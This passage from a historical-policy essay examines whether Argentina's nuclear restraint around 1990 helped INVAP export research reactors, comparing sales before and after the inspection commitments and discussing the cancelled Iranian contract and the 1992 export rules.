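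The meeting's most useful discovery concerns a proposal that Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, made on a visit to Buenos Aires and Brasília in August 1977. He suggested that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other outside the NPT. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the idea immediately. Argentine officials thought it promising and, according to Mallea and colleagues, tried repeatedly over the next few years to persuade Brazil. In March 1985 Alfonsín proposed bilateral safeguards. Sarney's government turned them down but agreed to a working group.

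Argentina had been willing to admit Brazilian inspectors, on equal terms, well before 1990. When Menem and Collor agreed on mutual controls at Foz do Iguaçu that year, Argentina got something its officials had sought for over a decade. Argentina made the harder concession in December 1991, when it let the IAEA inspect everything as well.

### How much Argentina feared Brazil

If Argentina wanted a weapons option only to match Brazil, the option's value depended on how likely a Brazilian bomb seemed. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015) examines this using the Rio meeting, newly released documents and other interviews. Some scholars hold that each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other. Others think the two were never that suspicious of each other, and that shared resentment of American policy drew them together. Scholars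 in the second group presume that Argentina's programme was civilian because they know of no evidence that anyone powerful there considered a weapon.

Spektor's findings on fear favour the second camp. He reports that Argentina had little fear of Brazil's intentions. Shafts that the Brazilian military had dug at Cachimbo, apparently for nuclear tests, came to light in 1986 and 1987. Argentina's government already knew about the site, although Brazil had never officially informed it, and chose to keep cooperating. Brazilian leaders, in turn, were not alarmed enough by Argentina's progress to respond to it directly.

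This is hard to reconcile with Carasales, who says Argentine observers undoubtedly feared a Brazilian nuclear explosion. The accounts may differ partly because they describe different periods. Camilión told the Rio meeting that policymakers in the two countries deeply distrusted each other in the 1970s, during the quarrel over the Itaipu dam on the Paraná river. The countries settled that dispute in 1979, and Spektor notes that by 1984 Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war. An option that seemed prudent in 1974 could have seemed outdated by 1987. The witnesses' habit of playing down old quarrels may explain the rest of the difference.

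Spektor thinks that some suspicion remained. He describes a US embassy cable of December 2009 about what Argentina would do if Brazil left the system of mutual inspection or developed a nuclear weapons capacity. Argentine officials called this unlikely, but said that they would respond with an advanced peaceful technology, perhaps a nuclear-powered icebreaker, and not a weapon. They were talking to American diplomats and could hardly have said anything else. Still, this is almost exactly the situation in which Carasales believed that an earlier government would have felt obliged to build a bomb. Officials still wanted to keep up with Brazil, but they now described a civilian way to do it.

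### What the archives add

Dunlap's doctoral thesis in history, *Parallel Power Play* (2017), follows the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programmes from 1945 to 1995. He spent eleven months on research in the two countries, reading diplomatic files and interviewing participants. He finds that both governments wanted national pride, industrial development and influence in South America, and that they constantly watched each other's progress.

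Dunlap also shows that the junta that took power in March 1976 kept the nuclear programme's goals and gave it a much larger budget. CNEA continued to pursue the plan it had already drawn up for 1975 to 1985, at a cost of about 5.5 billion dollars. This undercuts Karp's suggestion that things might have gone very differently if the programme had had more resources in the 1970s. On the day of the coup, armed men under a naval captain seized the physicist Máximo Victoria and eight CNEA colleagues, who were experts in reprocessing and plutonium separation, and interrogated and tortured them. Their detention suggests that the junta was not in a hurry to obtain plutonium, though the purge was political and may have had nothing to do with nuclear plans.

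He traces the secret enrichment project, which began in 1978, largely to suppliers' behaviour. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Canada insisted that Argentina join the NPT and accept full-scope safeguards before it would carry out contracts the two had already signed. A 1978 US law then restricted nuclear exports to countries that refused such safeguards. Mallea and colleagues add that American officials were blocking the low-enriched uranium Argentina needed for the research reactor it was selling to Peru. This gave Argentina, which hoped to export reactors, a commercial reason to make its own fuel.

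Pilcaniyeu therefore had at least three possible uses: fuel for submarines, fuel for customers' reactors, and material for a bomb if Brazil ever made one necessary. Officials could have supported the plant for different reasons, and nobody had to choose among these uses while it was being built.

Some of the files that might settle whether Argentina had a nuclear weapons programme are still closed. Dunlap reports that a handful of senior diplomats control access to restricted folders at the Argentine foreign ministry, and that researchers still can't see material on sensitive technology from the 1970s and 1980s. He relied partly on individuals who shared their own papers and memories. He writes in his abstract that both countries had ended "early-stage weapons development programs" by 1995, but in his introduction he writes that neither government seriously pursued a weapon and that how far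 each went is still hotly debated. So far no one has shown that there was a weapons programme, but the evidence does not yet justify Carasales's certainty that there was none.

### Nine reasons for the change

Carasales gives nine reasons why Argentina accepted binding commitments. He treats them as complementary.

| Reason | How Carasales explains it |
|---|---|
| The end of the Cold War | One superpower had disappeared, and nuclear weapons seemed less important and almost impossible to use |
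| The spread of treaties | Nearly every country had joined the NPT, so staying outside binding agreements was no longer politically possible |
| Relations with the United States | Menem chose to align Argentina with Washington, for which non-proliferation was a central policy |
| Foreign pressure | Resisting it became more and more expensive, though its influence is easy to overestimate |
| Access to technology | Supplier restrictions were hurting, and officials expected commitments to bring foreign help |
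| CNEA's decline | The state could no longer afford to treat it so generously, but this was not decisive |
| The end of the race with Brazil | Neither country had to spend money just to keep level |
| The two presidents | Alfonsín and Menem took a personal interest and led stable governments |
| The foreign ministry's leading role | Its diplomats understood the international climate and were readier to accept limits than nuclear or military officials |

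Carasales ranks alignment with the United States first. Once Menem had chosen it, he says, rejecting a policy that Washington cared about so much would have been unthinkable. He mentions other signs of this alignment, including that Argentina was the only Latin American country to send a ship to the Gulf War, backed the operation in Haiti, and changed its votes at the United Nations. Menem's government also later cancelled a nuclear contract with Iran. Guido di Tella, Menem's foreign minister, explained the thinking in a 1996 interview, calling the United States "the principal creditor, the principal investor".

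Di Tella's words fit two explanations equally well, Solingen's, based on the economic interests of a liberalising coalition, and Hymans's, based on a "sportsmanlike subaltern" national self-image, so they don't show which motive mattered more.

Alignment with the United States explains only the later part of the change. The military governments of Argentina and Brazil signed their nuclear agreement in 1980, when Argentina was at odds with Washington, and both saw cooperation partly as protection against American pressure. Carasales calls the rapprochement with Brazil the foundation of everything that followed, and thinks no Argentine government could have accepted the later treaties without it. Menem's policy toward the United States can explain why Argentina moved from trusting Brazil to accepting obligations that the whole world could verify. As a career diplomat, Carasales may be inclined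 to give foreign policy too much credit, but the order of events supports him here.

The retired ambassador's list does not include any hope of winning more reactor contracts by accepting inspection, or of placing Argentine diplomats at the head of international bodies. His list alone is not conclusive, and INVAP's managers might have written a different one. But given his contacts in the foreign ministry, he should have heard of such a bargain if it had persuaded the government.

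### The help that Argentina hoped for

Argentine officials expected new commitments to bring considerable foreign help with nuclear technology, and Carasales admits that this was too optimistic. He adds that Argentina's nuclear industry was by then so run down that it had less use for imported technology and supplies. At the Rio meeting, witnesses from the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear sectors also regretted technological and commercial opportunities that had never materialised, though they meant joint projects between the two countries.

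According to Dunlap, Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, visited Argentina in November 1977 wanting the government to ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Carlos Castro Madero, the naval officer who headed CNEA, surprised him by proposing that Argentina ratify if the United States sold it heavy water, which its power reactors needed. A month earlier, the US embassy had reported that some Argentines saw ratification as a loss of sovereignty, a weakening of Argentina's position against Brazil or a surrender to foreign pressure, while others saw it as a way to bargain for better treatment from Washington.

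The cable is some of the best evidence of what Argentina wanted in return for its restraint. Embassy staff wrote it at the time, and unlike the later witnesses they had no Argentine reputation to protect. It suggests that in 1977, under a military government, Argentina was willing to ratify at least one of the treaties in exchange for supplies for nuclear power stations. No such deal was completed, and Argentina did not ratify until 1994.

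In both periods, Argentine officials hoped that restraint would make it easier to buy nuclear technology. The claim that Argentina was rewarded for restraint is about different benefits, selling reactors and leading the IAEA. Argentina may well have gained these because of its commitments, but there is little sign that anyone offered them in exchange, or that Menem's government accepted the commitments to get them.

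### A bomb, an option or freedom from inspection

The claim that Argentina gave up a bomb has the least support of any reading. Karp, the sharpest critic of the official account, does not claim that any government decided to build one, and Hymans looked for people who wanted a weapon and found none of importance. If Argentina did give up a bomb, its later success would be striking evidence that civilian achievements can make up for a very large sacrifice. The closed files could still show that it did, but their possible contents are not a sound basis for a general lesson.

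It is much more likely that Argentina gave up the option to build a bomb. Carasales's own concession suggests this, as does the enrichment plant, even if its builders had submarines or exports in mind. But the option's main use was to answer a Brazilian bomb, and Brazil accepted the same inspections under the same agreements. Argentina's most direct compensation was therefore immediate, because Brazil could no longer prepare a weapon in secret. That made the exchange worthwhile even without reactor sales or a post in Vienna. By 1990 Argentine officials had also largely stopped fearing a Brazilian bomb, so they had less need of the option.

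All the witnesses and scholars agree that Argentina gave up its freedom from international inspection. In doing so, it lost some pride, some commercial secrecy and a bargaining tactic with suppliers. If it gave up nothing else, its later reactor sales look more like business won through openness than a reward for renouncing power. The commitments might still have caused the sales, but the case would then show what a country can gain from transparency, which is a smaller claim than that it can be content without a weapon.

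Foreign governments, however, could not be sure of Argentina's intentions and were responding to what they feared. Even if Argentina never had a weapons programme, the United States and other suppliers had reason to value no longer having to worry about one, and might have treated Argentina better as a result. In that case, Argentina benefited from having looked more dangerous than it was. Another government could not expect the same treatment for giving up something that nobody had worried about.

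## The export record before and after the commitments

If accepting inspection made foreign buyers more willing to buy from Argentina, its reactor sales should differ before and after 1990. The earlier sales matter as much as the later ones because they show what Argentina could sell while it still refused full-scope safeguards.

Most of the figures come from INVAP staff. *Research Reactors in Argentina* (Ordóñez, 2010) gives the power and dates of the five reactors Argentina had exported by then. *INVAP perspectives and initiatives for proliferation resistance as research reactor's designer* (Doval, Villarino et al., 2022) covers the later projects. The business newspaper El Cronista published the terms of the Dutch contract when INVAP won it in January 2018. INVAP has little reason to misstate a reactor's power, but its views on why customers chose it need more caution because it is the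 seller.

| Buyer and reactor | Contract | Start of operation | Thermal power | Price | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, RP-0 | About 1977 | 1978 | 10 watts | – | Delivered; new type of fuel since 1991 |
| Peru, RP-10 | Late 1970s | 1989 | 10 MW | – | Operating; makes isotopes |
| Algeria, NUR | 1985 | 1989 | 1 MW | – | Upgrade to 3.5 MW planned (October 2022) |
| Egypt, ETRR-2 | September 1992 | 1998 | 22 MW | – | Operating (October 2022) |
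| Australia, OPAL | July 2000 | 2006 | 20 MW | US$200m | Operating (October 2022) |
| Brazil, RMB | May 2013, for basic engineering only | Planned for 2030 | 30 MW | US$12m for early engineering, shared with an Argentine reactor | Work on the reactor pool in progress; memorandum towards a construction contract |
| Saudi Arabia, LPRR | By January 2018 | – | 70 kW | – | Under construction (October 2022) |
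| Netherlands, PALLAS | January 2018 | First chain reaction expected April 2031 | 25 MW | €40m for the first phases; about €300m expected for the whole project | Under construction since September 2025 |
| United States, Coquí | None for construction | – | – | – | Conceptual design complete (October 2022) |

Neither Ordóñez nor Doval and colleagues give prices for the reactors sold to Peru, Algeria, Egypt or Saudi Arabia, so the before-and-after comparison has to use megawatts, which roughly indicate a reactor's size but are a poor guide to its value. OPAL, for example, produces slightly less heat than the Egyptian reactor, but its designers also had to accommodate scientists who study materials with neutron beams.

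### How INVAP learned to build reactors

Argentina had started up five research reactors by 1972, four years before INVAP existed. CNEA became INVAP's first important customer. INVAP built RA-6, a small reactor at Bariloche that began operating in 1982, and worked on the secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in the same years.

Peru, which had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Argentina in 1968, was the first foreign buyer. It has two Argentine-designed reactors, RP-0 and RP-10. RP-0 is a critical assembly, a reactor core that runs at almost no power and is used to train staff and measure how neutrons behave. RP-10 is a million times as powerful. Nuclear Engineering International credits INVAP and CNEA jointly with designing both, but Vicente Campenni, who ran INVAP in 2018, told El Cronista that the Algerian reactor was the first his company had sold. Both accounts can be right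 if CNEA made the Peruvian sale and INVAP worked on it as a partner.

INVAP therefore acquired its basic skills from a programme that foreign governments distrusted, and probably learned some of those skills from the project they worried about most. This complicates the idea that reactor exports were a reward for restraint. If Argentina had bought its technology abroad and accepted every inspection from the start, it would have aroused less suspicion but might have had no reactors to sell.

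CNEA has remained INVAP's partner as well as its customer. In 2014 the two jointly won the tender to supply fuel for RP-10, 25 years after the reactor started up. Hymans, in an email quoted in Buenos Aires Times' *Iran offered lesson by Argentine bid to head nuclear agency* (2019), said Argentina's decision to leave the programme to CNEA's professionals helped protect it from the country's turbulent politics. A customer that expects to need fuel and spare parts for decades would value that continuity.

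### Megawatts on either side of the line

Argentina sold three reactors before the declaration of November 1990, and all three were running by the end of 1989. Their combined thermal power is about 11 megawatts. Sales to the next two buyers, Egypt and Australia, added 42 megawatts, so almost four-fifths of the capacity Argentina had exported by 2006 came after the declaration.

Restraint did not noticeably speed up Argentina's reactor sales. The country sold three reactors before November 1990 and completed two more in the following sixteen years. If the Peruvian sale dates from about 1977, contracts with new customers came roughly seven or eight years apart: Peru, Algeria in 1985, Egypt in 1992 and Australia in 2000. The reactors became larger, but Argentina had already sold a 10-megawatt one under a military government that refused full inspection.

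The megawatt comparison also depends heavily on whether the Egyptian sale counts as before or after the commitments. Argentina took them on over more than four years, and the sale fell in the middle of that period. The table below divides the 53 megawatts at four dates, dating the Egyptian sale first by when INVAP submitted its bid and then by when it signed the contract.

| Dividing line | Before and after, using Egypt's bid (February 1991) | Before and after, using Egypt's contract (September 1992) |
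|---|---|---|
| Declaration with Brazil, November 1990 | 11 and 42 MW | 11 and 42 MW |
| Signing of the four-party safeguards agreement, December 1991 | 33 and 20 MW | 11 and 42 MW |
| Safeguards agreement in force, March 1994 | 33 and 20 MW | 33 and 20 MW |
| Argentina joins the NPT, February 1995 | 33 and 20 MW | 33 and 20 MW |

Most of the exported capacity came before the last two dates, when Argentina was fully bound. With only five reactors, one sale can reverse this result, so the totals are weak evidence.

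### Egypt bought during the transition

INVAP submitted its offer to Egypt less than three months after Menem and Collor signed their declaration at Foz do Iguaçu. Designing and pricing a 22-megawatt reactor normally takes longer than that, so INVAP had probably started work before the two presidents met. When it submitted the offer, the governments were still negotiating inspectors' access to all of Argentina's nuclear material.

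Egypt's choice of INVAP is harder to classify as before or after the commitments. Ordóñez counts five firms in the competition. Between the bid and the contract, Argentina signed both the Guadalajara treaty and the four-party safeguards agreement. An Egyptian official who worried about Argentina's reputation, or about Washington's reaction, could see that Argentina was changing its policy. But the safeguards agreement did not take effect until a year after construction began in Egypt, so when Egypt signed the contract, the IAEA could not yet inspect its supplier's enrichment plant.

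Egypt either found Argentina's signatures reassuring enough or did not much care about them. The earlier sales make the second explanation somewhat more likely, since Peru and Algeria had bought reactors from Argentina when it offered no such assurance. But Egypt was spending more, on a much larger reactor, and may have been more careful. An Egyptian record of how officials ranked the five bids would be far better evidence than the dates.

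The sale to Egypt mattered to INVAP in any case. Ordóñez calls it the largest turnkey industrial export (one in which the seller hands over a finished plant), paid in cash, in Argentina's history up to 1998. The reactor reached full power on 11 March 1998, a little over two years before INVAP signed its contract with Australia, so INVAP could show the Australians a working reactor of the size they wanted. If Egypt would have bought the reactor without Argentina's commitments, some of the experience that helped INVAP win in Australia was not a result of restraint either.

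### The projects since Australia

INVAP's offer came first in a 2009 tender for PALLAS, a reactor to be built at Petten, on the Dutch North Sea coast, but the Dutch authorities dropped the project because of the global financial crisis. After they revived it in 2015, INVAP formed a consortium, ICHOS, with companies from the Dutch group TBI and beat South Korean and French competitors. The first phases, worth €40 million over about two years, covered design and licensing. Campenni expected the whole project to cost around €300 million.

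President Mauricio Macri announced the contract at the World Economic Forum in Davos, during a meeting with the Dutch prime minister and the Netherlands' Argentine-born queen. The announcement was unusually prominent for €40 million of engineering work, which suggests that the government valued the sale partly for the standing it brought, as status theory predicts.

PALLAS is now under construction, more slowly and probably at greater cost than INVAP expected. According to INVAP, the Dutch health ministry in 2022 set aside €30 million for that year and €129 million for each year after it. Three years at €129 million would exceed Campenni's estimate. Xataka's *Países Bajos está levantando un reactor nuclear entre dunas y agua subterránea* describes a difficult site where workers dug about 21 metres down through sand, clay and peat, partly under water. Formal construction began on 29 September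 2025, and the builders finished the third level below ground in the second quarter of 2026. The IAEA lists April 2031 for the first chain reaction.

INVAP is not the main builder of the PALLAS reactor. In INVAP's *NRG PALLAS and partners celebrate the start of the PALLAS-reactor construction* (2025), the programme's director describes FCC as the construction partner and ICHOS as the design partner. INVAP's income will come from the design and any specialised components it makes in Argentina, so the project's total cost greatly overstates what the sale is worth to INVAP.

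Brazil's multipurpose reactor, the RMB, has moved even more slowly. World Nuclear News' *Argentina and Brazil progressing their multipurpose reactors* dates its development from 2008. INVAP signed the contract for the basic engineering in May 2013 and had finished the detailed design by October 2022. In September 2025 INVAP and Brazil's nuclear commission signed a memorandum setting terms for negotiating a construction contract. World Nuclear News' *MoU signed for Brazil's planned multipurpose reactor* reports that the commission aims to start construction in 2026 and finish in 2030. El Observador's *¿Por qué Brasil cava una enorme piscina para garantizar su seguridad?* describes work advancing on the reactor's pool but mentions no signed construction contract with INVAP.

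The Brazilian project has a clearer link to restraint than any other. INVAP's *Nuclear cooperation between Argentina and Brazil* (2013) presents it as part of the two countries' long cooperation. Nuclear Engineering International lists Amazul, which belongs to the Brazilian navy, among the institutions involved. Brazil would hardly have let a company from a rival it distrusted design such a reactor alongside its navy. But the rapprochement that made this possible began in 1980, ten years before the commitments, and mutual inspection strengthened it.

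The Saudi reactor is a tiny training reactor with 70 kilowatts of thermal power. In the United States, INVAP completed a conceptual design for Coquí, a reactor that would only make isotopes, but it has not sold a reactor to an American customer. American investors have put money into INVAP's technology in Argentina. According to Modern Power Systems' *First SMR deal in Argentina is nuclear investment landmark*, a company owned jointly by INVAP and a US investment group plans to build a power reactor near Buenos Aires.

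### Why wealthy buyers came late

Only developing countries signed with Argentina before 1995. Australia, Saudi Arabia and the Netherlands signed later. This is the best evidence in the export record that Argentina was rewarded for its restraint. Status theory predicts this pattern, since the approval of advanced states should follow good behaviour. But other things also changed between Algeria's order and Australia's.

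Experience explains a good deal, since by 2000 INVAP had a large reactor running in Egypt, an advantage it lacked in 1990. When El Cronista asked Campenni why the Dutch had chosen INVAP twice, he first cited its unbroken record of building reactors and OPAL's performance and punctual delivery. He also mentioned the backing of CNEA, Río Negro and the national government, but not treaties. Later sales also built on earlier designs. Ordóñez told the newspaper that PALLAS belongs to the same family as OPAL, uses low-enriched fuel and has its core in an open pool of purified water. World Nuclear News' *Twin research reactor contract for Invap* describes OPAL as the reference design for the Brazilian reactor and for RA-10, its Argentine twin, which CNEA plans to begin commissioning by the end of 2026.

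Price may have mattered too, but INVAP's accounts omit the rival bids, so nobody can say how much cheaper INVAP was. A weak currency is a poor explanation for the most important sales, the Egyptian and Australian contracts, because INVAP won both while Argentina fixed the peso at one to the dollar, from April 1991 until January 2002. The 2002 devaluation may have made OPAL more profitable to build, since many of INVAP's costs were in pesos, but it came too late to influence Australia's choice. It could have helped with the Dutch bid.

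Competitors leaving the market cannot explain Argentina's win in Australia. Ordóñez names the other bidders as Canada's AECL, France's Technicatome and Germany's Siemens, all established suppliers. There may have been fewer competitors by 2018, when El Cronista mentioned only French and South Korean rivals for the PALLAS reactor, but Argentina still faced real competition.

The age of existing reactors is a more interesting explanation for why wealthy buyers appeared around 2000. Many rich countries built research reactors in the 1950s and 1960s and didn't need new ones while those still worked. OPAL replaced an older Australian reactor, and PALLAS will replace one that has run since 1961. Ordóñez said in 2010 that isotope-producing reactors were old everywhere. These countries might therefore have started buying when they did whatever Argentina had signed, because their reactors needed replacing.

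A Dutch or Australian government would have been very unlikely to accept a bid from a country with an uninspected enrichment plant. But INVAP's rivals were at least as acceptable as suppliers. Canada, Germany and South Korea had accepted full-scope safeguards, and France was one of the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. Argentina's commitments could hardly have given INVAP an advantage over them. At most, they removed a reason to disqualify INVAP, which still had to win on its design, record and price.

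Brazil accepted the same inspections as Argentina, under the same agreement and on the same day, but it has not become an exporter of research reactors and is buying the design of one from Argentina. Restraint was clearly not enough to win sales to rich countries, though it may have been necessary.

"Playing by the rules has enabled our industry's development," Grossi told the Buenos Aires Times in August 2019. He was campaigning to lead the IAEA and had every reason to praise the rules, but he said only that compliance had enabled the industry's development, which is a weaker claim than saying it had been rewarded. INVAP also lost business because of the alignment with Washington that accompanied the commitments, which led Menem's government to cancel a contract with Iran.

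If restraint made the sale of OPAL to Australia possible, it also contributed indirectly to the exports that followed from OPAL. The argument that Argentina was rewarded commercially therefore depends largely on how Australia chose its supplier.

### Reactors first, enrichment later

Grossi gave his fullest account of Argentina's commercial strategy in an interview with Jonathan Tirone of Bloomberg, which the Argentine blog Artepolítica reposted. The interview probably dates from mid-2014. Grossi was then chairing the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a post he held from 2014 to 2016 according to the intergovernmental nuclear energy forum IFNEC (2019).

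According to Grossi, a lack of money paralysed the domestic nuclear programme in the mid-1980s. Argentina had mastered enrichment but decided not to expand it to an industrial scale straight away. It concentrated on research reactors and fuel design, looking for "products and expertise which were marketable". He thought the strategy had succeeded in making Argentina a credible medium-sized supplier with a clear niche.

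Grossi's account places the decision to specialise several years before the inspections, which fits well with the 1985 date of the Algerian contract. Argentina seems to have specialised because its government could no longer pay for a complete nuclear industry and its engineers needed foreign orders to replace domestic ones. Diplomacy had little to do with it. But Grossi was speaking decades later as a diplomat defending his country's record, and he may have been describing budget cuts as a strategy in hindsight.

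The choice made commercial sense. Companies such as Rosatom and Westinghouse sell power reactors and then the fuel for them, a business that favours large producers. But Doval and colleagues write that almost every research reactor is unique, because each customer wants a different mixture of experiments, isotopes and training. A company with a few hundred good engineers can compete to build them. INVAP also invites customers' staff to join its design teams, which appeals to countries that want to learn the technology as well as buy a reactor.

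Enrichment also mattered to reactor exports, because a country that sells reactors has to be able to promise fuel. Argentina had learned this when American officials blocked the uranium for Peru. Once it had accepted full-scope safeguards, it met the main condition that the 1978 US law set for nuclear supplies and could more easily buy enriched uranium abroad. This made an expensive enrichment plant much less necessary to the reactor business, and may be the most practical thing that restraint did for exports.

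Argentina had also only postponed industrial enrichment. In the same article, Tirone reported that the government had told the Nuclear Suppliers Group in a statement of 25 June that it would become the eleventh country to enrich uranium on a large scale. *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order* adds that Argentina began developing its own laser enrichment method when it reactivated Pilcaniyeu in 2010. A purely commercial supplier would have had little reason to return to gaseous diffusion after three decades, but Hymans's proud nationalist or a government that was hedging would have had one.

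### Isotope and fuel plants

INVAP also exports plants for use with reactors. Many of them help produce molybdenum-99, which decays into the isotope that hospitals use most often for scans. Operators place small uranium plates in the reactor, where fission creates the molybdenum. They then dissolve the plates and separate out the molybdenum in hot cells, which are heavily shielded chambers operated from outside.

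This trade has its own proliferation risks. Producers traditionally made the plates from highly enriched uranium. CNEA developed low-enriched uranium plates in 2002, and INVAP designs its plants around them. The chemistry still resembles reprocessing because both involve dissolving irradiated uranium behind thick shielding, so a supplier's reputation for respecting safeguards probably matters more for these plants than for a small training reactor.

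| Buyer | Export | Date or status |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Isotope production plant | Supplied |
| Egypt | Plant to manufacture reactor fuel | Supplied |
| Peru | Fuel for RP-10, with CNEA | Tender won in 2014 |
| India | Isotope plant | Work in progress in January 2018 |
| Brazil | Design of an isotope plant for the RMB | Contract signed on 9 May 2025 |

INVAP (2025) presents the Brazilian plant as a way for Brazil to meet its own isotope demand and depend less on imports. Argentina once wanted an independent nuclear industry for the same reason, and it now earns money by helping other countries develop their own.

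Egypt bought both kinds of plant and India bought the hot cells, so the customers for this equipment have not been mainly rich countries. INVAP also sells smaller products. Under an agreement that took effect in August 2026, a Japanese company will distribute INVAP's gamma-ray monitor, which produces live images of radiation and helps operators find the source. *INVAP comienza a vender sus artefactos nucleares en Japón* (Abel, 2026) includes a comment describing this as Argentina's first sale of nuclear technology to Japan. INVAP has also been doing early site studies in Uganda.

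### Satellites, radar and INVAP's income

Río Negro province owns INVAP, but the company earns its income from contracts. El Cronista reported that INVAP had turnover of 3.2 billion pesos (roughly US$200 million at 2017 exchange rates) in its latest financial year and its sixteenth consecutive annual surplus. By 2019 it had 1,400 employees and orders worth US$918 million, according to the Buenos Aires Times.

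Much of that work is unrelated to reactors. According to the Buenos Aires Times, INVAP used its position in nuclear technology to expand into aerospace and defence, and the company now has separate divisions for space, defence and medical systems. The published totals do not separate satellites and radar from the rest, so their share of income is uncertain.

The first phases of the Dutch contract brought in about €20 million a year, around an eighth of INVAP's turnover at the time, before its Dutch partners took their share. INVAP also had work in Brazil, Saudi Arabia, India and Algeria, but much of this was design, renovation or small-scale construction. Reactor exports had made INVAP known internationally, but most of its staff probably did not depend on them for work. The company also relied on domestic orders, including the RA-10 reactor and a set of nuclear medicine centres for the national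 government.

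## Two sales compared: the cancelled Iranian contract and the Australian reactor

Argentina's treaties could have helped INVAP by leading foreign governments to steer contracts to the company as a reward for Argentina's restraint. Or they might only have allowed INVAP to compete for contracts, with no assurance of winning, as long as it turned some customers away. The dates and sizes of its reactors fit both explanations. Telling them apart requires looking at how Australia, a respectable buyer, chose its supplier, and at what happened to the contract with Iran, which the United States distrusted.

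### The Tehran research reactor

INVAP's work in Iran began with converting a research reactor from HEU to LEU, a job that most opponents of proliferation would have welcomed. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*, the United States supplied Iran with the 5-megawatt reactor in 1967, along with 5.58 kilograms of HEU to run it. Argentina took on the conversion in 1987 and later supplied 115.8 kilograms of LEU fuel under safeguards.

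NTI dates the conversion to 1987, but that can only be the year the contract was awarded or the work began. In 1990 the IAEA described the reactor as still running on its original fuel, for a few hours a day at less than 2 megawatts, while Iranian staff worked on the switch to fuel bought from Argentina. The agency made an agreement with Argentina and Iran to supply the enriched uranium, which an Argentine manufacturer would turn into fuel elements. By the end of 1991, IAEA experts had advised Iran on the specifications and helped it bring the fuel from Argentina.

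The preamble to the three-way agreement credits Argentina with a demonstrated commitment to preventing proliferation. Such praise is usually a courtesy, but the IAEA was working with Argentina on a sale to Iran while agency inspectors still had no access to Pilcaniyeu. Argentina evidently did not need to accept full inspection to win this kind of business or to get the agency's help with it.

### The shipment that Argentina stopped

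In early February 1992, Menem's government stopped INVAP from shipping a small reactor to Iran. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, attributed the decision to pressure from the United States and Israel. Reza Amrollah, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, protested that Iran needed the reactor "to train engineers and manufacture medical equipment, not to wage war", and said that Iran would sue. Argentina still refused to deliver the reactor but offered money.

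The two Jewish Telegraphic Agency reports give different values for the contract. The earlier one gives 18 million dollars for the reactor, and the later one gives 48 million for a contract that also covered other work, including the new core for the Tehran reactor. Both figures can be right if the reactor accounted for 18 million of the 48 million, but the one-digit difference could also be a typing error. Argentine technicians completed the rest of the work, and the United States did not object.

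What Argentina held back is harder to establish. Both reports describe a reactor "with uranium-refining capabilities", which makes little technical sense because reactors do not refine uranium. A separate plant purifies it and converts it into the compounds used for fuel. Most likely, either the order combined a small reactor with a uranium plant, or officials described a uranium plant to journalists who took it for part of a reactor, but nobody can be sure without the contract itself. The difference matters because a training reactor of a few kilowatts would have brought Iran no closer to a bomb, whereas a conversion plant would have given it a step in the fuel cycle that it could not easily buy elsewhere.

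The dispute ended out of court, after negotiations that the agency's sources called "hard and unfriendly". Iran had asked for $90 million, and Argentina agreed to pay $5.5 million. INVAP was building the Egyptian reactor at the time and bidding for a contract in Thailand, so losing the Iranian contract had not driven it out of the market.

Argentina could have delivered the reactor without breaking any treaty or other formal commitment. Iran belonged to the NPT and had accepted inspection of all its nuclear material, and the NPT permits sales to such countries under safeguards. Menem's government gave way because it had chosen to align itself with Washington. The suspicion of Iran had some basis. According to NTI, between 1988 and 1992 Iran secretly carried out reprocessing experiments on material that it had irradiated in the Tehran reactor. A supplier that relied only on Iran's formal acceptance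 of safeguards could therefore have helped a concealed programme.

On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the AMIA Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires and killed 86 people, by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's count. Argentina's government accused Iran of involvement, and the two countries withdrew their ambassadors. Argentine prosecutors later alleged that anger over the cancelled nuclear contracts was part of the motive. Critics reply that the two governments were still negotiating over the contracts, which would have given Iran a reason to avoid a rupture. The news agency's reports partly support the critics, since they show Iran threatening legal action and discussing compensation even after the bombing. But such talks do not rule out a violent motive. The allegation remains unproven, so the attack is not a known consequence of Argentina's restraint.

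### The export rules of April 1992

Less than three months after stopping the shipment, Menem turned case-by-case refusals into a general policy. His statement of 27 April 1992, which appears in the IAEA's *Declaration of the Argentine Government on a Regime for Sensitive Exports* (1992), required exporters to obtain a licence before selling nuclear equipment, missiles or the chemicals used to make chemical weapons.

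The nuclear rules treated reactors and fuel-cycle plants very differently. As a general rule, the government would refuse to license exports connected with converting or enriching uranium, reprocessing fuel, producing heavy water or fabricating plutonium. It could approve a reactor or enriched uranium if Argentina had a nuclear cooperation agreement in force with the buyer's country. That country also had to:

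- have a full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA;
- confirm that it would not use the goods for anything related to nuclear explosives;
- apply suitable safety standards;
- ask Argentina's permission before passing the goods, or material made from them, to anyone else.

Meeting these conditions did not entitle a country to buy. Officials would judge each application separately and take "international considerations" into account, a phrase broad enough to cover an American objection. Exporters also had to apply for a licence for unlisted goods if they knew or suspected that the buyer would use them in a weapons project. A new national commission would oversee the system, and the government promised to report regularly to Congress on the licences it granted and refused.

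The declaration also gave the government 30 days to decide whether existing nuclear contracts could continue. By then it had already stopped the Iranian shipment. If that shipment included a conversion plant, the new rules would have barred it. If it contained only a training reactor, Iran could have met the safeguards condition, and officials could have refused the shipment only by using their discretion.

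The new rules narrowed INVAP's market. Before 1992, Argentina had required customers to accept inspection of what they bought, but not of all their other nuclear facilities. Algeria, for instance, ordered a reactor from Argentina in 1985 but did not join the NPT until 1995, so the sale would probably have failed the new safeguards test.

Menem expected the measure to help Argentina buy technology, not to bring more reactor orders. According to the declaration, it would help extend the country's access to advanced technology through international cooperation. Valle Fonrouge (2003), in *Desarme nuclear*, a disarmament study published by a UN research institute, makes the same argument for developing countries in general, because they have to buy technology abroad and sellers want to be confident that they will use it peacefully. Argentine officials had expressed a similar hope about buying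 technology to the US embassy in 1977.

### How Australia chose a supplier

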